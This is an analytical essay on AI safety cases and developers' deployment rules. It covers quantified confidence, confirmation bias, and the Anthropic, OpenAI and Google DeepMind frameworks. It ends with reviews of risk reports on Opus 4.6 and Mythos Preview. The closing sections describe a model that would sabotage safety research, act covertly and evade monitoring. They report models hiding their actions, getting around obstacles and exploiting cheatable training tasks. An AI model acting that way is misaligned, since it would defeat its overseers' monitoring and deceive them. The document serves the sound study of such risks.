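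For illustration, they gave the premises probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these, which assumes that the premises are independent, gave a confidence of about 0.17. They also calculated a cautious lower limit by adding up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracting the total from 1. The doubts came to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the lower limit was zero.

To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven premises would have to be about 99.3% likely, or about 99.9% likely in a case with fifty premises. Both methods also give lower confidence when a developer spells out a hidden assumption, because this adds another doubt to the total even though it improves the argument. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, and regard the results as useful for comparing versions of a case but not as absolute measures.

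One way to estimate these probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested this panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers and found it better calibrated than the human forecasts they used for comparison. The panel then gave a 67% probability to the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut their models down, and 19% to the doubt that models would scheme to get past the extra training. Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points, but copies of one model probably share the same mistakes, so this consistency is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

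Many engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure: how many of the known defeaters the team has resolved, such as 8 out of 10. This avoids false precision, but a team that found only two defeaters and resolved both would have a perfect score.

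Even a reliable figure for confidence in a safety case would not give *p*, the probability in the decision formula that the model is unsafe. A model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, as an engineer pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists. If the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and one in fifty models with a failed argument is unsafe, then *p* is only 1 in 1,000, but the one-in-fifty figure has to come from outside the case.

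Barrett and colleagues advised giving executives a visual summary that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among experts and the numerical confidence. Analysts should report a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because people tend to take more risks when they hear the reassuring version, and should define "unacceptable risk", preferably in numbers. An evaluator would add a signed statement of their judgement, the doubts they had explored and the evidence that could have disproved the claim. The numerical confidence in the example summary is low, and Barrett and colleagues thought an executive would be right to question it.

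### Whether the executive understands the case

A safety case doesn't give an executive grounds to believe its conclusion unless the executive has understood the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that this has become a practical problem. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Now developers are under pressure to decide quickly, and an AI system can write a coherent case that no person understands.

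They proposed two additions. The first is a document that sets out what the decision-maker needs to understand and why that is enough. It lists the simplifications in the safety case and explains why each is "true enough" for the decision. Treating test trials as independent, for example, might be harmless in one case and a serious error in another.

The second is a personal statement in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough and backs the claim with evidence. She must show that she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Her understanding should cover the argument for safety, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. She also records what she does not understand and whether it matters. In the virus case, an assessor might ask her what she would do if an outsider's tools raised the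 model's score from 8% to 25%.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robot maker wanted to use an AI system to write its software. They designed tests of understanding, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that executives who pass make better decisions. They expect that the understanding needed for the most serious decisions will probably be spread across several people and documents. In that case, there may be no single executive who has warrant for the whole claim.

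### Starting the case before the model is finished

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until they retire the system. Most writers on AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that testers found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues object that careful decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument for its safety.

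Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover decisions made before and during training, such as removing material about weapons from the training data. They also want developers to record the risk left after each measure and who accepted it. Advocates of AI safety cases often point to the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent doesn't support AI safety cases if developers use the name without the methods.

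Their criticism is persuasive, because testing has limits and developers need other evidence. The design process is an obvious place to look for it. OpenAI's September proposal for safety documents before further training is a step in this direction. But an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a part will bear a load, whereas AI researchers know much less about how a choice in training will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many numerical methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. Evidence from training may therefore add less to an AI safety case than evidence from design adds to an aircraft's.

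### Acceptably safe to whom?

The top claim of a safety case is usually that a system is "acceptably safe" or poses no "unacceptable risk". In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) asks who the risk is acceptable to, and given what other considerations. He regards acceptability as a social question rather than a technical one, and thinks the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help answer it.

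Under British safety regulation, a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop reducing the risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the nuclear industry, the risk owner works within official limits on the risk of death. The risk owner for a frontier model is usually its developer, which profits from the release, while most people exposed to the risk have no say in the decision.

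Published examples of risk limits also differ greatly. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance of a catastrophe during a deployment, with thousands of deaths as one possible definition of a catastrophe. For a year-long deployment, this limit is 10,000 times looser. Neither group was recommending its figure, but a developer could build a logically valid case around either and call its model acceptably safe.

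A limit for each model also doesn't account for how many models there are. If companies released fifty models a year, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* show that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was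 "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases in general, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other work that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose task is to show that a system is safe may overlook dangers that do not fit their argument. For example, an AI developer might unknowingly choose a test that is unlikely to bring out the ability it hopes the model lacks. A regulator who follows a developer's safety argument step by step may adopt the same outlook and miss the same dangers.

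Some engineers reply that safety cases are no more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an earlier exchange on the same mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. Another participant knew companies that had presented the same evidence for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator, and had seen no systematic bias in the assessors. These are the impressions of experienced people, but nobody in the exchange had measured the bias.

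Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) took the objection about confirmation bias seriously but rejected some others as based on false premises, including the objection that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. By Feakins and colleagues' account, which Habli co-wrote, that objection largely holds for frontier AI.

Other defenders want to add people with the opposite bias. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which defence and prosecution are both partisan and the court learns from their disagreement. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong wish to find the system safe.

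Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that outside experts write "risk cases" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case, with at least as much expert effort going into the risk cases as into the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

A developer's bias and a critic's bias correct each other only if both sides have similar skill, time and access. Unlike a prosecutor, who can examine the evidence independently of the defence, an outside critic of an unreleased model depends on the developer for the model, the test results and the time to study them. A critic may also overlook the same danger as the developer. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed despite having an independent adviser. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety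 Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### Warrant for belief and permission to act

Analysts using Assurance 2.0 proceed as if a premise were true once the evidence for it is strong enough. This is acceptance in Cohen and Bratman's sense. For each premise, the analysts face Rudner's question of how strong the evidence needs to be. Someone also has to decide whether to tolerate the doubts that remain at the end.

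A sound safety case can still justify belief. A person who understands the case can justifiably believe that a model is unable to help with a dangerous task if the model fails at much easier tasks, the argument is short, and outsiders have tried hard to break it. Belief is harder to justify when the case depends on many safeguards, the staff who run them and the model's own good behaviour. A reader may then have good reason to believe each premise separately but not the conclusion, because the small doubts add up.

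A developer can use a safety case to show that a risk is below a limit, but for the developer to have permission to deploy, the limit must come from someone with the authority to decide what risk other people should bear. If a regulator has set the limit and a sound case shows that the model meets it, the developer has both good grounds to believe the risk is below the limit and permission to deploy. If the developer set the limit itself, it has the same grounds for belief but only its own permission.

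An executive may also approve a deployment without believing the top claim, because she has accepted the remaining doubts. Even if this is trust by policy, the safety case still gives her a record of the premises she accepted and of what should make her stop accepting them. In the seven-day example, if the developer learned that a new kind of AI-assisted attack had gone unnoticed for a month, it would know that a premise was false and that it could no longer rely on the case.

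## What do developers' own rules require before deployment?

A developer that argues its model's risk is below a limit has usually set that limit itself, in its safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework, and each words its condition for release differently, without giving a probability. Anthropic's leaders judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI's advisers have to be confident that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's staff have to argue that they have reduced severe risks "to an acceptable level".

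The rules also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

### Anthropic's original promise

In May 2025, Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a particular level for each capability threshold. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

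The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

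Anthropic also changed how it decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. At first it used tests specified in advance, with a sixfold margin for further growth in the model. In 2024 it replaced them with an "affirmative case" that the model was still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also admitted that in one area its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict that margin with confidence. An affirmative case can draw on more evidence than a fixed test, but it gives people who want a launch more room to argue. To compensate, the 2024 policy required Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not make the case.

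### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model's knowledge could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, and described the step as precautionary and provisional. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the previous standard.

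The new protections included classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's policy required the company to presume, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, that Opus 4 was dangerous, even if nobody there believed it. The company lacked the evidence to overturn that presumption. The presumption was reasonable because unnecessary classifiers waste some computing power and block some legitimate questions from biologists, whereas leaving out necessary ones could contribute to many deaths.

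But the doubt applied only to the model's abilities. Once Anthropic had assumed that the model could be dangerous, it had to rely on the new safeguards to make the release acceptable. Eight days before the release, it had also relaxed one of the standards those safeguards had to meet. Level 3 security had previously been required to protect against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state, and the amended version exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. That may well be right.

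The precaution was also easier to take because the safeguards were ready. Had they been months away, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold back its best model while competitors released theirs. The Opus 4 decision therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to add safeguards when in doubt, but not that it would have paused, a step GovAI had always thought unlikely.

### The 2026 rewrite

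Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

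GovAI reports a second reason, honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any rule triggered by doubt can create the same incentive, because the people who would have to add the safeguards or pause also decide whether there is doubt.

Version 3.0 also replaced the threshold for automating research with a much higher one. Under the old rule, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the old threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the requirement to write such a case, though the company's sabotage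 report on Opus 4.6 had addressed some of the same questions.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, both of which it publishes. It describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether, and if so why, the company believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

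This is close to the reasoning behind the decision formula. The policy counts benefits to the world rather than to Anthropic, so it doesn't consider only the company's own money. But it requires no figures, and Anthropic weighs the benefits itself. It also has no rule for what happens if Anthropic finds the benefits insufficient. Presumably the two executives would withhold the model, but the policy leaves the decision to them.

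An executive can approve a risk report without believing that the models are safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Under the old policy, the company could not openly call a model dangerous and proceed anyway without invoking the exception or breaking the promise in that policy.

### GovAI's assessment

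GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic seemed more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. With the commitment in place, deploying such models would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and GovAI doubts that disclosing an unacceptable risk in a risk report would get the same attention.

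On reflection, GovAI took a more favourable view. It considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its reasoning. GovAI preferred the third option, and thought the risk reports were especially valuable because they also cover models Anthropic uses only internally.

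GovAI still objected that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It said Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. GovAI also worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the risk reports.

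Some critics objected to the broken promise itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments when making important decisions. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had let people think the pause was more binding than it was. Such complaints separate trust from mere reliance, since people who had only been predicting Anthropic's behaviour could blame only themselves for a wrong prediction. The loss of trust also matters in practice, because under the new system Anthropic asks outsiders to believe what it writes about its own risks.

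### What a "strong argument" has to show

Version 3.0 moved the strictest requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. The argument has to cover more as models become more capable:

- For a model that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument covers individuals and small teams, including any who steal the weights. The developer would probably need to show that users cannot reliably get past its safeguards.
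- For a model that companies rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, the developer has to argue that it won't do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first it may be enough to show that the model lacks the ability.
- For a model that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, the argument has to cover teams backed by leading states, malicious employees up to and including the chief executive, and the goals of the model itself. The evidence has to meet a very high standard, because AI systems may by then have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

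A strong argument is much like a safety case whose top-level claim is already specified. Anthropic leaves the standard of proof open, since it does not define "strong" or give a level of confidence. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether the arguments are adequate.

Anthropic does not bind itself to these recommendations in general. For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet them but will not guarantee it. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

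- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of its own. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does.

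Third, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover what seems the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor can make a strong argument, so it does not have to delay. It could still do so, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

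In 2025, when Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it had to apply the stricter protections. Now, however, the duty to delay does not apply if Anthropic cannot tell how far ahead it is or how good its competitors' safeguards are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and will have to use its best judgement.

The commitments may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. Under the policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, partly because of automation. Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, so it is unclear whether any model yet counts as "highly capable".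 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time.

### OpenAI: confident advisers and an executive who accepts the rest

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, a model could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the Critical level, a model could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards adequate for that level, the framework requires it to "halt further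 development".

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in this version and now handles them under other policies. The choice of categories can matter as much as the standard of proof. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so a model whose only dangerous capability was carrying out cyberattacks would trigger OpenAI's rules but cross none of Anthropic's thresholds.

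*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the standard for High models "super vague". The objection is that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the right requirement for any dangerous model, so it gives no guidance on what to do with a particular one. The framework does provide some detail. For each way harm could occur, staff choose safeguards, a method of measuring how well each one works, and a score it has to reach. For example, they might measure how long OpenAI takes to block a newly discovered way around its filters. But OpenAI sets these scores case by case, so an outsider who reads only the framework can't tell whether a filter has to stop 90% of dangerous requests or 99.99%.

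OpenAI's framework assigns belief and acceptance to different people. The Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment if it is "confident" in the safeguards, which is a belief that evidence can support or undermine. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". They can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the group cannot block a decision by delaying. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

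So a release can follow OpenAI's procedure even if the advisers do not believe the safeguards are sufficient. The framework still forbids a release without sufficient safeguards, but the executive who decides whether to proceed also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders could see any disagreement if OpenAI published the advisers' opinion. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and lets employees request a summary of the advice, but it does not promise to publish the advice itself.

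OpenAI has also acted when it was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

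### How marginal risk changes the standard

Both companies take into account the risk that other developers create. Suppose a company releases a model with weak safeguards, and the chance of a catastrophic attack within a year rises from almost zero to 1%. A second company then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards. Attackers already had most of what they needed, so the chance rises only to 1.1%. The second company can truthfully say that its model adds 0.1 percentage points.

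But the first company can now say the same thing. If it withdrew its model, attackers would use the other one, and the chance would fall by only 0.1 points. Each company counts 0.1 points as its own, and neither counts the remaining 0.9, even though the risk would nearly disappear if both withdrew their models.

Anthropic's definition partly guards against this, because it subtracts only the risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems. A risk is avoidable if the competitor would improve its safeguards once Anthropic did. When the argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, Anthropic also has to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then have to approve the report.

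OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it has made the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition permits large reductions. For example, if the other developer's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 60%. The main limit is therefore the requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself, even though it is the company that wants the change.

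The two companies also start from opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards high unless it can confirm that a competitor has weakened the case for them. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy worked the same way, but its new one starts with lower safeguards and raises them only if competitors raise theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead. OpenAI's default is safer when little is known about competitors. Whether competition can justify lower safeguards at all is a separate ethical question.

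### Google DeepMind: approval of a safety case

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and the current one, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April 2026. The current framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Announcing an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that when a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case for them. The model can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews and approves the case. Staff continue to revise the case afterwards.

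Of the three companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring an argument before release. In September 2025 it added that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This makes someone at Google responsible for stating that a risk is acceptable, but the company also supplies the argument and decides what "acceptable" means. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its new, earlier capability levels but found the new governance section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

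| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, as announced in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly riskier models | A High or Critical capability | A critical capability level |
| Standard of proof | Belief that benefits justify the risks; a "strong argument" only if Anthropic has a clear lead | Confidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that severe risks are at "an acceptable level" |
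| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major part | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body |
| If the standard is not met | No automatic stop; delay if a competitor commitment applies | No deployment; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No general release |

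OpenAI and Google DeepMind have firmer written rules for stopping a deployment than Anthropic does, but at all three companies the rules depend on staff judging that the conditions for stopping have been met. Anthropic's policy gives outsiders more to check because the company must explain why it is proceeding, as well as state that its safeguards passed.

The companies can also rewrite the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes and the company's leaders decide. A rule is supposed to be harder to relax under pressure than an estimate of risk, but it is only slightly harder if the company can change the rule shortly before a launch. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of the differences, so outsiders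 can see a change but may have no time to object before it applies. Requiring several months' notice before weakening any safeguard, with an exception for emergencies, would make it much harder to relax the rules for a particular model.

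## What supported the deployment decisions of 2025 and 2026?

An executive who approves a deployment is only as justified as the evidence she has, whatever a safety framework requires. Anthropic has published a good deal of that evidence since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial risk report on the models the company had deployed by that summer. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of those models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR examined their argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has reviewed several later reports, usually with access to unpublished material.

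### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The worry is that a model able to do research by itself could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to give a model with dangerous goals the means to cause great harm. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also argued that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

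In the summary, Anthropic called the model "far from" being able to automate research fully. In the passage that METR examined, Anthropic made only the much weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be useful any longer, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The main survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, even though one of the five never answered the question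 directly.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified a more basic problem. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each put it at 1%. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the answers therefore gave no support to the claim that the risk was very low rather than just below 50%.

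The survey also nudged people towards the reassuring answer. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressured these people strongly, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted that people accurately judge how AI affects their productivity, because of its own experiments with programmers.

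METR thought the argument had gaps even if the survey was right. A model that wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results could speed up AI research enormously while people still chose the direction. It would not have fully automated research, but it could bring about much of the danger that Anthropic described. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

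Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. But METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by the time it published its review in May, people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

### Why a true conclusion needs good support

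The poor survey matters even if the risk was very low, because the months of public use came only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. They can justify keeping the model in use, but not the decision to release it.

A weak method also gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose Anthropic used the same survey for ten successive models, and staff put the chance of the tenth replacing a researcher at 45%. They would again tick the lowest box. By then, nine correct conclusions would have given everyone confidence in a survey that could never have detected the problem. An outsider who checked only whether the conclusions turned out true would not notice the flaw until the tenth model.

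METR's suggested improvements to the survey would have been easy to make, so its weakness is harder to excuse. Anthropic could have offered an option below 1%, let people write in any percentage, worded the questions neutrally and surveyed more of its staff. METR also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power.

The approval of Opus 4.6 fits the first reading of a sign-off, "we believe it is safe", because Anthropic stated a belief and METR assessed whether the evidence supported it. The published evidence did little to support that belief. People who used the model every day may have had better grounds for it than a tick-box could record. Unpublished details, such as examples of the model's mistakes, counted in Anthropic's favour with METR, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company before it could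 agree.

### Mythos Preview and an argument in two parts

By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model might act against its developer's wishes in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as undermining safety research or planting weaknesses in code. The company rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

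Anthropic split the question in two. It first estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, using behavioural tests, trial use by staff, checks on the training data and experience with earlier models. It then estimated how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. A harmful act needs both an attempt and a success, so the overall risk is one probability multiplied by the other:

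P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Anthropic gave no figures, but suppose the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making an attempt, and an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. Both estimates rely on tests of whether the model can act covertly, for example by keeping a secret or by reasoning without writing its thoughts down. If the model is better at this than the tests suggest, both estimates are too low. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and that the two probabilities would then each be one half. This adds 1 in 4,000 to the risk, bringing the total to about 1 in 2,900. Most of that total comes from the chance that the tests underestimated the model's ability to act covertly. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about versions of a program that fail on the same inputs applies here too.

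Anthropic also argued that earlier models had been widely used without the warning signs that a persistent hidden aim should have produced, and that it had made Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It was similarly cautious about experiments in which researchers had deliberately tried to create misaligned models. Small changes to normal training had not readily produced a model with subtle or consistent bad aims, but the researchers had used far less capable models.

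Anthropic disclosed much that weakened its own case. It had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model. It screened its training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, but had not measured how many the screening caught and knew that some had got through. The model sometimes got around obstacles in worrying ways to finish a task, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they did. Anthropic thought none of this posed a significant risk at the model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

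Limiting access to Mythos Preview made external dangers small enough for Anthropic to leave them out of the assessment. It did little to reduce the dangers inside the company, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model extensively, often as an autonomous agent, and most of the ways to cause harm that Anthropic listed involve work inside an AI company.

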